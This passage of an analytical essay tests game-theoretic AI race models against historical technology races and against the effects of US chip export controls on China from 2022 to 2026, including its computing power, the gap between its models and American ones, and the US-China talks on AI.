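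The larger American force may have created a different danger. In July 1961 military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise nuclear attack. Some of them apparently expected the United States to have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike by late 1963, according to The American Prospect (1994). That expectation is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's forecast, made a month earlier, of 550 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The plans also show a risk that most of the models leave out, which is that the leader in a race may be tempted to use a long lead.

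### Sputnik, South Africa and the treaty

Sputnik is the model's example of rivals who discover they are close. Before the launch, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and Eisenhower gave the speed of its satellite programme little priority. Afterwards he sped the programme up. One launch attempt failed in December 1957, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. By the mid-1960s, NASA was receiving more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

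All of this evidence concerns speed and spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race probably carried less risk than other technology races, and their example of its dangers is the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, long after the United States had reached the Moon. A failed launch also harms the country that attempts it, not its rival, so the space race lacked the central danger in the model.

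The space race and the missile race also overlapped. The Soviet Union used the same rocket for its first ICBM and its space programme, and Parkinson and Potter trace the missile-gap controversy partly to the Sputnik launches. The same launches therefore appear twice in the two-by-two table, once as public proof that the rivals were close and once as part of a secret race in which the United States thought it was far behind.

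South Africa's place in the table is harder to defend. It worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had six by 1990, when it began to dismantle the programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because South Africa's rivals didn't know how far behind they were. But this argument treats South Africa as a leader with a large lead, while the table describes the risk taken by a laggard when the gap is small. South Africa was a laggard compared with the superpowers, but that gap was also large. The programme wasn't completely secret either, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa. None of South Africa's neighbours was trying to build a bomb, so there may have been no race to prevent.

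The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to illustrate states staying safe because they know they are far behind. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. North Korea, which did build them, is treated as an exception because its enmity is high. But the model gives states no way to stay out of the race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues concede, so it can't explain why most states never started. They also mention that treaty members receive technology and that a weapons programme would risk international retaliation. Either could be enough to explain why states that know they are behind hold back. Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing pact explains this case better because it includes an exchange.

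### The bomb after Germany dropped out

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned a secret meeting at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans and end complex life on Earth. His calculations were flawed, and his colleagues thought the danger improbable, but the physicists kept worrying until the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues link the decision to go ahead to the fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

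They also use the project to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published fission results. By 1942, American and British officials were confident a bomb was possible. Secrecy tightened, and the project's cost rose to 0.4 percent of American national income in 1944. This sequence fits the model, but a government with no rival would also spend more on a weapon once it knew the weapon would work.

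The end of the German threat provides a sharper test. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence team that followed the armies into Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Germany surrendered the following May. The first race model implies that, with Germany out of the race, the United States should have been willing to wait for any further calculation that might settle Teller's question, but it tested the bomb ten weeks after the surrender. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in passing that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious.

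Some participants did change their minds. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 once he knew that Germany had no bomb. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to take up the research. After the war he said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail, but neither he nor Rotblat controlled the programme.

Fear of Germany explains the start of the bomb project much better than its continuation. A simpler explanation for the continued work is that the United States was still fighting Japan and expected the bomb to shorten the war, so it had reason to hurry even without a competitor. The project also had a large staff and budget, and its leaders wanted a result to show for them. A defender of the race model could say that the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the rival, and some officials did already think of the bomb in those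 terms. But if a new rival can always replace one that drops out, continued work can never count against the model.

### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it in closed cities. Stafford and colleagues report that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times. The best-known leak, of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979, killed dozens of people. The biological weapons case is the closest to the models, because carelessness in a weapons programme could have started an epidemic on both sides.

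According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said the possibility of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's announcement was a trick to hide continued work. These are scientists' recollections and may not reflect what the political leaders who approved the money believed.

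The leaders could have chosen the same expansion for two opposite reasons, each calling for a different remedy. If they thought the Americans were cheating, they were in a trust game, and inspections might have reassured them. If they thought the Americans had really stopped and saw a chance to get ahead, they were in a prisoner's dilemma and would have held back only if they feared a penalty. The convention provided neither inspections nor automatic penalties. China could respond to an American promise to slow AI development in the same way if it could not check that the promise was being kept.

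### What larger samples add

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their four cases to illustrate a model they had already built. They did not list every technology race and check how many fitted the model, so the apparent match is weak evidence for it. Only the atomic bomb and the Soviet biological programme, which are outside their two-by-two table, provide much information about precautions.

Statistical studies of arms races cover many more cases, but they count wars, while the danger in the models is an accident caused by haste. Early work by Lewis Fry Richardson and Michael Wallace found that wars were more common after rapid arming, but Horn (1987) found that brief bursts of arming did not make war more likely. Sample (1997) found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that races involving nuclear weapons or bitter rivals were not. The result for bitter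 rivals does not contradict the models, in which enmity never reduces the danger, because the models concern accidents rather than wars. A correlation with war is also difficult to interpret, because governments that expect a war have good reason to arm.

A direct test of the models would need accident rates from programmes with and without a rival, because accidents also happen without a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study of high-containment laboratories in the United States that found about one accidental infection per 100 person-years of full-time work. Genetic evidence also suggests that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 began in a research laboratory. Nobody has published a comparable rate for the Soviet weapons laboratories, so it is unknown how much of their poor record was due to rivalry with the United States.

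## What happened after the chip controls of 2022

Export controls are the nearest thing to a field test of the race models, because one government has deliberately tried to slow another's AI industry. After four years, analysts can estimate how much computing power China has and how far its AI models trail American ones, and Beijing's retaliation is public. But nobody has measured how the controls affected enmity, as the race models define it, or whether developers in either country became more careful.

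### Four years of controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions of its chips that stayed just within the limits, including the H800. A year later the department restricted those too, and Nvidia made the much weaker H20 for the Chinese market. Since 2025 the policy has changed direction several times.

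| Date | US action |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20, which halts sales |
| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 after all |
| December 2025 | It allows sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip |
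| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' access to chips in data centres abroad |

The Trump administration promised strict conditions on H200 sales. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the would-be buyers. It isn't clear whether the department adopted any of the edits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, *When the chips are down*, whose subtitle describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the race. That description fits Nvidia's role here better than the game-theoretic models do, because the models treat each state as a single player.

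The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the government approved 879,868. The records mark several of the largest approved orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Still, a Chinese university that is on the US export blacklist and has close ties to the army bought several H200s in October 2026.

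By then Washington had turned its attention to Chinese companies renting chips abroad. These companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could legally use them over the internet in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how a US agency was mapping this practice in August 2026, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew attention to it. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting this access, which took effect three days later. Anyone supplying chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

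The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the rule restricts factories from transferring advanced chips designed by unapproved companies. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

It is unclear how well the rule will be enforced. It came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A week later Huang, who opposes strict controls, returned to the job with President Trump's support.

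### The lead in chips

Estimates of China's computing power come from outside analysts, and they don't agree closely. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They project that Chinese companies will have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, about 23 percent of it abroad. ChinaTalk put the share abroad at more than a third in April 2026 and about a fifth in November. It built a new model for its estimates between those dates, so the drop is weak evidence of a change in what Chinese companies were doing. ChinaTalk's estimate of the share abroad is higher, at a third, for computing power that can train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

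Controls may not be the only reason China has so few chips. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that works on AI risk, reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Poorer companies would buy fewer chips even in an open market. Still, the licence requests suggest large unmet demand. In six months, companies asked to ship twice as many chips as the Institute for Progress thinks China will have in total. Applicants who expected to get only part of what they asked for may have inflated their requests, but demand probably still exceeds supply.

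The institute also expected China to add computing power equal to about 1.3 million H100s in 2027, half of it through remote access. Its analyst Tim Fist thinks the new rule could cut that remote access roughly in half. The table shows what this would mean if chips arrived at a steady rate and Chinese factories made no more than expected. The last column shows how long the rule would delay China in reaching each total.

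| Effect of the rule | China's computing power at the end of 2027, in H100s | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million | None |
| Halves new remote access | 2.7 million | 3 months |
| Stops all new remote access | 2.35 million | 6 months |
| Stops it and ends existing access | 2.0 million | Nearly 10 months |

The title of ChinaTalk's article puts the gain at six months, which in this rough calculation requires near-complete enforcement. The H200 approvals were a bigger decision than the rule. The H200 counts as roughly equal to the H100 in processing power, so delivering everything approved in six months would have added an amount equal to about half of China's estimated total, more than the annual reduction in the third row.

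### The gap between models

A chip lead matters in the race models only if it becomes a capability lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports, from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Supporters of controls found this alarming. But a gap in percentage points can shrink because the best models are approaching the top of a test's scale, so recent studies more often measure how long ago American models reached the scores Chinese models get now.

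By that measure the gap was about six months in late 2026. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models scored about as well as American ones had six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a report by the research group Epoch AI, which found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article also cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the frontier. Some open models aren't Chinese, so the two estimates don't show that the Chinese gap widened over the autumn.

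Other evidence suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models has widened somewhat. In late November 2026, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index published by the company Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of the difference comes from newly added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months if American companies also stop Chinese developers from copying their models through distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

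It is too early to credit the November rule with delaying Chinese models. Ten days after BIS issued it, Reuters reported that Zhipu's next flagship model, expected that month, was behind schedule. Foreign data centres that already served Chinese customers had until February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule could not yet have cut off much computing power, although suppliers may have withdrawn early. Lin quotes a person familiar with Moonshot in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, who said the company's major releases might move from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing.

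A sixteenfold advantage in computing power has given American developers a lead of about half a year in models. A policy that adds a few months to China's delay in chips may therefore add fewer months, or none, to the lead in models, unless it also blocks the ways Chinese developers have been compensating for having less computing power.

### How Chinese developers coped

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a then little-known Chinese company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. It claimed to have trained the model for about $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, since a company without the best chips had caught up by using fewer chips more efficiently.

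The $6 million covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek said it had used H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023. If so, the release showed a gap in the first version of the controls that Washington had already closed. It also showed real skill, and 80,000 Hours, which supports tighter controls, calls DeepSeek's model "revolutionary" for what it achieved with fewer chips.

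*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, by Singh, reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China. According to ChinaTalk, he found the fingerprint of Blackwell chips in six models. He made the claim in a social media post, and it needs independent checking. If it is correct, the Chinese companies must have rented or smuggled the chips, and their success counts against the enforcement of the controls more than against the idea behind them. Opponents of the controls can fairly answer that a policy should be judged by how governments run it.

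Smuggling is poorly measured. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips and that no single company could stop it, but he didn't say how many. Nvidia now requires cloud providers outside the United States to use software that verifies where its chips are, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, whereas the US government approved nearly 880,000 for China in six months.

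Distillation needs far fewer chips than training from scratch. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the crackdown on distillation to have an effect sooner than the limits on remote computing, because distillation helps with updates to existing models, while large new models need the computing power. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it, because the two overlap in time.

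China's remaining response is to make more chips at home, as opponents of controls have long predicted. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, says its next one will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Analysts quoted by Lin think Huawei may fill part of the gap by 2027, but they expect the performance lag to widen first.

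But China wanted its own chip industry before 2022. It set up national chip investment funds in 2014 and 2019, and a third, the largest, in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The third fund may reflect the controls, the longer trend or both. The H20 and H200 reversals make the effect of the controls even harder to judge, because each time Washington reopened sales, it also gave Chinese buyers a reason to doubt that the supply would last.

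### Retaliation and talks

China's clearest response to the chip controls came in December 2024, when it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which chip and weapons makers need. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest limits on chip technology and equipment. China's April 2025 controls on rare earths followed President Trump's tariffs, so they can't count as a response to chip policy alone.

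These measures gave Beijing leverage. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). According to the article, the mineral controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea that October, and China suspended the December 2024 ban for a year.

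The remote-access rule, which appeared three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, tested this truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated the two sides' understandings. Yet on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban, although only until 27 January 2027. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of goodwill. The ban on sales to the American military stayed in force.

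Talks about AI also continued. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders' earlier meetings in 2026 had produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. In Shenzhen, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to China's account of the meeting. The dialogue therefore survived the first weeks after a major tightening of the controls, which is evidence against the strongest claims about lost trust.

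It is weak evidence, though. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing stayed friendly because it needed to stop further controls. A government can stay friendly with a rival even when it fears that the rival will win. The talks may also have shaped the controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

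Mineral bans don't reveal enmity in the models' sense, but we can calculate how large a rise in enmity would cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead. If the American lead grew from six and a half months to nine, it would be 38 percent longer. Treating months of lead as a measure of capability, Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies that controls would make the leader safer as long as they raised Beijing's enmity by less than 38 percent, for example from 0.6 to no more than 0.83. Nobody can say whether the actual change was below that threshold, because no study has tried to measure Chinese leaders' enmity before or after any of the controls.

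### Precautions and the case for a longer lead

Supporters of the controls hope that a longer lead will let American developers slow down. Dario Amodei, who called for pacing in September 2026, argued that companies in democracies can slow by no more than their lead over China, so the lead should be as large as possible. 80,000 Hours argues for tighter controls on similar grounds. It says that people who think the United States can't be cautious because China would catch up overlook how much of China's progress depends on American chips. If Washington cut off the supply, it argues, the United States could make its systems safe before building more powerful ones.

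This is the best argument for controls, and it matches the models in which a leader takes more care when its lead grows. But the argument holds only if developers respond to a longer lead by slowing down, and no study has found that they do. No one has shown that Chinese developers became more or less careful, either. Chinese companies expect longer gaps between releases, but a shortage of computing power would cause those gaps, and a model released later isn't necessarily better tested.

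In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that a lead will ever seem long enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models trailing for a year, yet American commentators still described China as catching up. Qian thinks worry about China comes from things that have little to do with frontier models, such as its plans and resources, so better chip controls won't settle it.

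People have used the six-month lead to support both conclusions. 80,000 Hours cites it as a reason to think slowing down is possible. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted. In the models, leaders know the size of their lead and respond to it in a fixed way. Real officials also have to decide whether to use a given lead to slow down or try to keep it, and a chip policy doesn't settle that question.

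### Bargaining power and its price

The other argument for controls is that governments can trade access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares the supply chains for chips and nuclear materials. Each of the nuclear goods that governments control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. With so few suppliers, a small group of governments can more easily offer chips in return for inspections, risk assessments before large training runs, or audits of data centres.

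Washington hasn't made that trade. According to ChinaTalk, BIS will judge applications under the November rule case by case and hasn't said what factors it will consider. A Chinese developer therefore can't earn computing power by accepting inspections or publishing safety tests. The rule does require data centres to identify their customers, which could become the basis for audits. But a developer that moved from a rented cluster in Malaysia to a Huawei cluster in China would no longer be subject to those checks, and its progress would probably be harder to see.

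Nvidia makes the commercial case against controls. In January 2025 it said the AI Diffusion Rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Huang has repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. This view reflects a fear that Chinese buyers will otherwise build up a competitor, as Huawei's faster schedule suggests. Nvidia earns money from the sales it defends. Its 2025 complaint also concerned a rule that covered most of the world, so it isn't direct evidence about a ban on China alone.

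Abiri, by contrast, argues that nations don't have to give up safety rules to win the AI race, and one of his main reasons is that no technical lead lasts. AI capabilities spread as software does, so an advantage disappears within months, while the safeguards given up to gain it stay lost. His argument is against deregulation, and a supporter of export controls could accept all of it and still want to keep the lead for a few more months. But it limits what controls can achieve. If they extend the lead by only a few months, American developers would have to start using that time for safety work almost immediately.

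### Why before and after can't be compared

Comparing developers' precautions before and after October 2022 can't show how the chip controls affected safety. The main problem is that no one can observe what would have happened if China had faced no controls. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and the boom that followed would have changed how companies test and release their systems anyway. Nobody was measuring precautions across companies before then, so there is no baseline. Some restricted chips still reached China, and the US government loosened and tightened the controls while tariffs and action against distillation were changing the same industry.

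Comparing Chinese companies would be more promising. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than others do. DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei chips. Researchers could record now what safety tests each company publishes and how long it waits to release a finished model, then check again after 17 February 2027, when some existing data centres will need permission to keep serving Chinese customers. If the companies that lose the most computing power also cut the most testing, that would support Stafford and colleagues' worry that laggards will gamble.

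The comparison wouldn't show whether American companies became more careful, since they all gain the same lead at the same time. But an American developer that wants tighter controls on safety grounds could say in advance how many weeks it would slow down for each extra month of lead, so that anyone could check whether it did.

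## Whether the United States and China behave like the players in the models

Nobody has measured whether the chip controls made developers in either country more careful, so the case for applying race models to the United States and China depends partly on whether the models' assumptions fit the two countries. Events in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to most of those assumptions.

### One finish line

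In a model with a winner, both sides want to build the same system first. American official language often matches this assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The AI Action Plan begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI".

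In the plan, however, dominance mostly means that other countries use American technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' paper about technology companies as power brokers, describes a Trump administration divided over AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". A contest for customers has no fixed end, and whoever comes second still earns money. Views in the Biden administration were closer to the models. After the release of ChatGPT, some of its senior officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and that the first country to build it would keep its advantage permanently.

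President Trump disliked the term "AI" and proposed "super intelligence", which his government uses for the whole technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American use of the new term since September 2026 therefore doesn't show a change of goal.

In a 2017 plan, China set itself the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. This gives some basis to OpenAI's warning to the White House, quoted by Abiri, about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Specialists disagree about whether leading means building AGI first. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a cautious promise to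 "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state drive for AGI would require.

The evidence that China is racing comes mainly from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, points to the roadmap to superintelligence that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced with more than $53 billion of investment. Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest a fraction of what American ones do, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion stake in OpenAI. That comparison depends on choosing Zhipu, since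 Alibaba's announced sum is four times Microsoft's stake. But the general point holds, because American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres.

Whether China would join a race to AGI depends largely on why its plans neglect it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that a bet on sheer computing power wouldn't make sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money. If that is the main reason, China could start racing when its chip supply improves, whether through H200 sales or Huawei's factories. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gives a different reason, that the Communist Party has long treated AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. In that case, more chips would mostly go into factories and services. Published plans can't settle the matter, because a secret programme wouldn't appear in them. *Superintelligence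 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* limits its claim to China's public statements and behaviour.

### Governments that contain many players

The models treat each state as one player with one set of payoffs. But in September 2026 the heads of several American laboratories wanted a slower pace, while the US president said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. No company could arrange a slowdown alone, and the government, which could have imposed one on all of them, didn't want to. In the Intelligence Rising wargames, cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it.

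American policy also depends on who influences the White House. Transformer traces the 2022 chip controls to a small network of officials and researchers, some of them from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Trump's advisers came from a different circle. Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. The Biden administration withheld chips so that China would not reach AGI first, and the Trump administration sold them so that the world would run on American technology. Both gave the race with China as their reason, so a message about the race doesn't determine what a government will do about it.

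Chinese opinion is also divided. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Companies that train ever larger language models do not share this view.

The harm a message can do depends on the number of players. In the first model, with public capabilities, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, a lone developer takes every precaution, so the disaster risk is zero. Adding one rival raises the risk to 42 percent, and doubling the enmity between the two adds another 25 points. By these figures, persuading a country to start racing does more harm than angering one that is already racing. But whether China is racing matters less if American companies would cut corners anyway. With four American companies racing each other, the risk is already 61 percent,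 and a fifth racer from China raises it only to 67 percent.

### What each side knows about the other

Rivals see little of each other's unreleased AI systems, and they can disagree about how capable the released ones are. Tests of AI systems are less precise than counts of missiles, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two governments could reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than what it can do.

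Rhetoric can more easily sway beliefs that are only loosely tied to facts. According to Transformer, which cites the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch. The US Air Force's forecasts of Soviet missiles also came from an organisation that stood to gain if people believed them.

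Satellites eventually ended the missile gap, but nothing comparable exists for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. That might reduce the fear of surprise attack, but it wouldn't show whether a laboratory had taken proper care with a civilian model, which players in the trust game need to know.

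VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports the view of Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the first model, a small lead that both sides can see is the most dangerous position.

### Whether leaders fear the same disaster

Players in the models know how much danger each cut in safety adds. Leaders in both countries have spoken about the danger. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping said the two countries should ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control". In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks, said he wanted to guard against shared risks and keep "human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*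 (2026) reports.

Their policies show less sign of fear. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Earlier in 2026, Bessent himself had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that job cuts in early 2025 targeted the majority of federal employees who worked on AI, including AI safety. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for services that can influence public opinion, but much of what the rules restrict is political content. The rules are evidence that Beijing is willing to regulate AI firms, but they don't show that it fears losing control of AI.

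The first model can show what disbelief does. With unknown capabilities, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, both teams take every precaution. Now suppose that each team believes in only a fraction b of the danger that a cut in safety really brings. Solving the race as before gives a safety level of

µ/(en) − (1 − b)/b.

If b is 0.8, safety falls from 1 to 0.75, and if b is 0.5, it falls to zero. A rise in enmity still reduces safety by as much as before, until safety reaches zero. But a warning that moved both governments from b = 0.5 to b = 0.8 would cut the risk of disaster by 75 percentage points. The original model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that every player already believes in the full danger.

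Disbelief also has one advantage. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction have no reason to start a war to prevent it.

### The talks as a test of trust

In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI for the first time within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese summaries of this agreement are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

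A government that thought it was in a trust game would want to promise restraint in return for restraint, and to check that the other side was keeping its promise. Neither summary contains such an offer. An incident channel is useful without one in any of the games, even to two governments that both intend to race, because it helps each avoid mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The experts VOA consulted expected warnings about events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's websites or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. But news of accidents gives neither country a reason to think that the other would hold back.

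Trump's description suggests that the two countries are not in a trust game. He said that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that this was China's position too. If he was right, both countries prefer a joint race to joint restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's low-danger case, where racing is the only outcome that lasts and the players don't mind it. Xi's call for human control fits a trust game better, but it committed him to nothing.

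Bessent's plans for the next meeting were more promising, because he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A country that shares its testing methods gives its rival some evidence that it is careful, though sharing them doesn't prove that it uses them.

Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to warn each other. On 17 November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before. The two presidents met in Shenzhen that week and were due to meet again in Miami in December. McGuire had said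 that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

The talks are therefore good evidence that both governments want to avoid misunderstandings, but they provide little evidence about whether either would slow down if the other did.

### Whether safety costs speed

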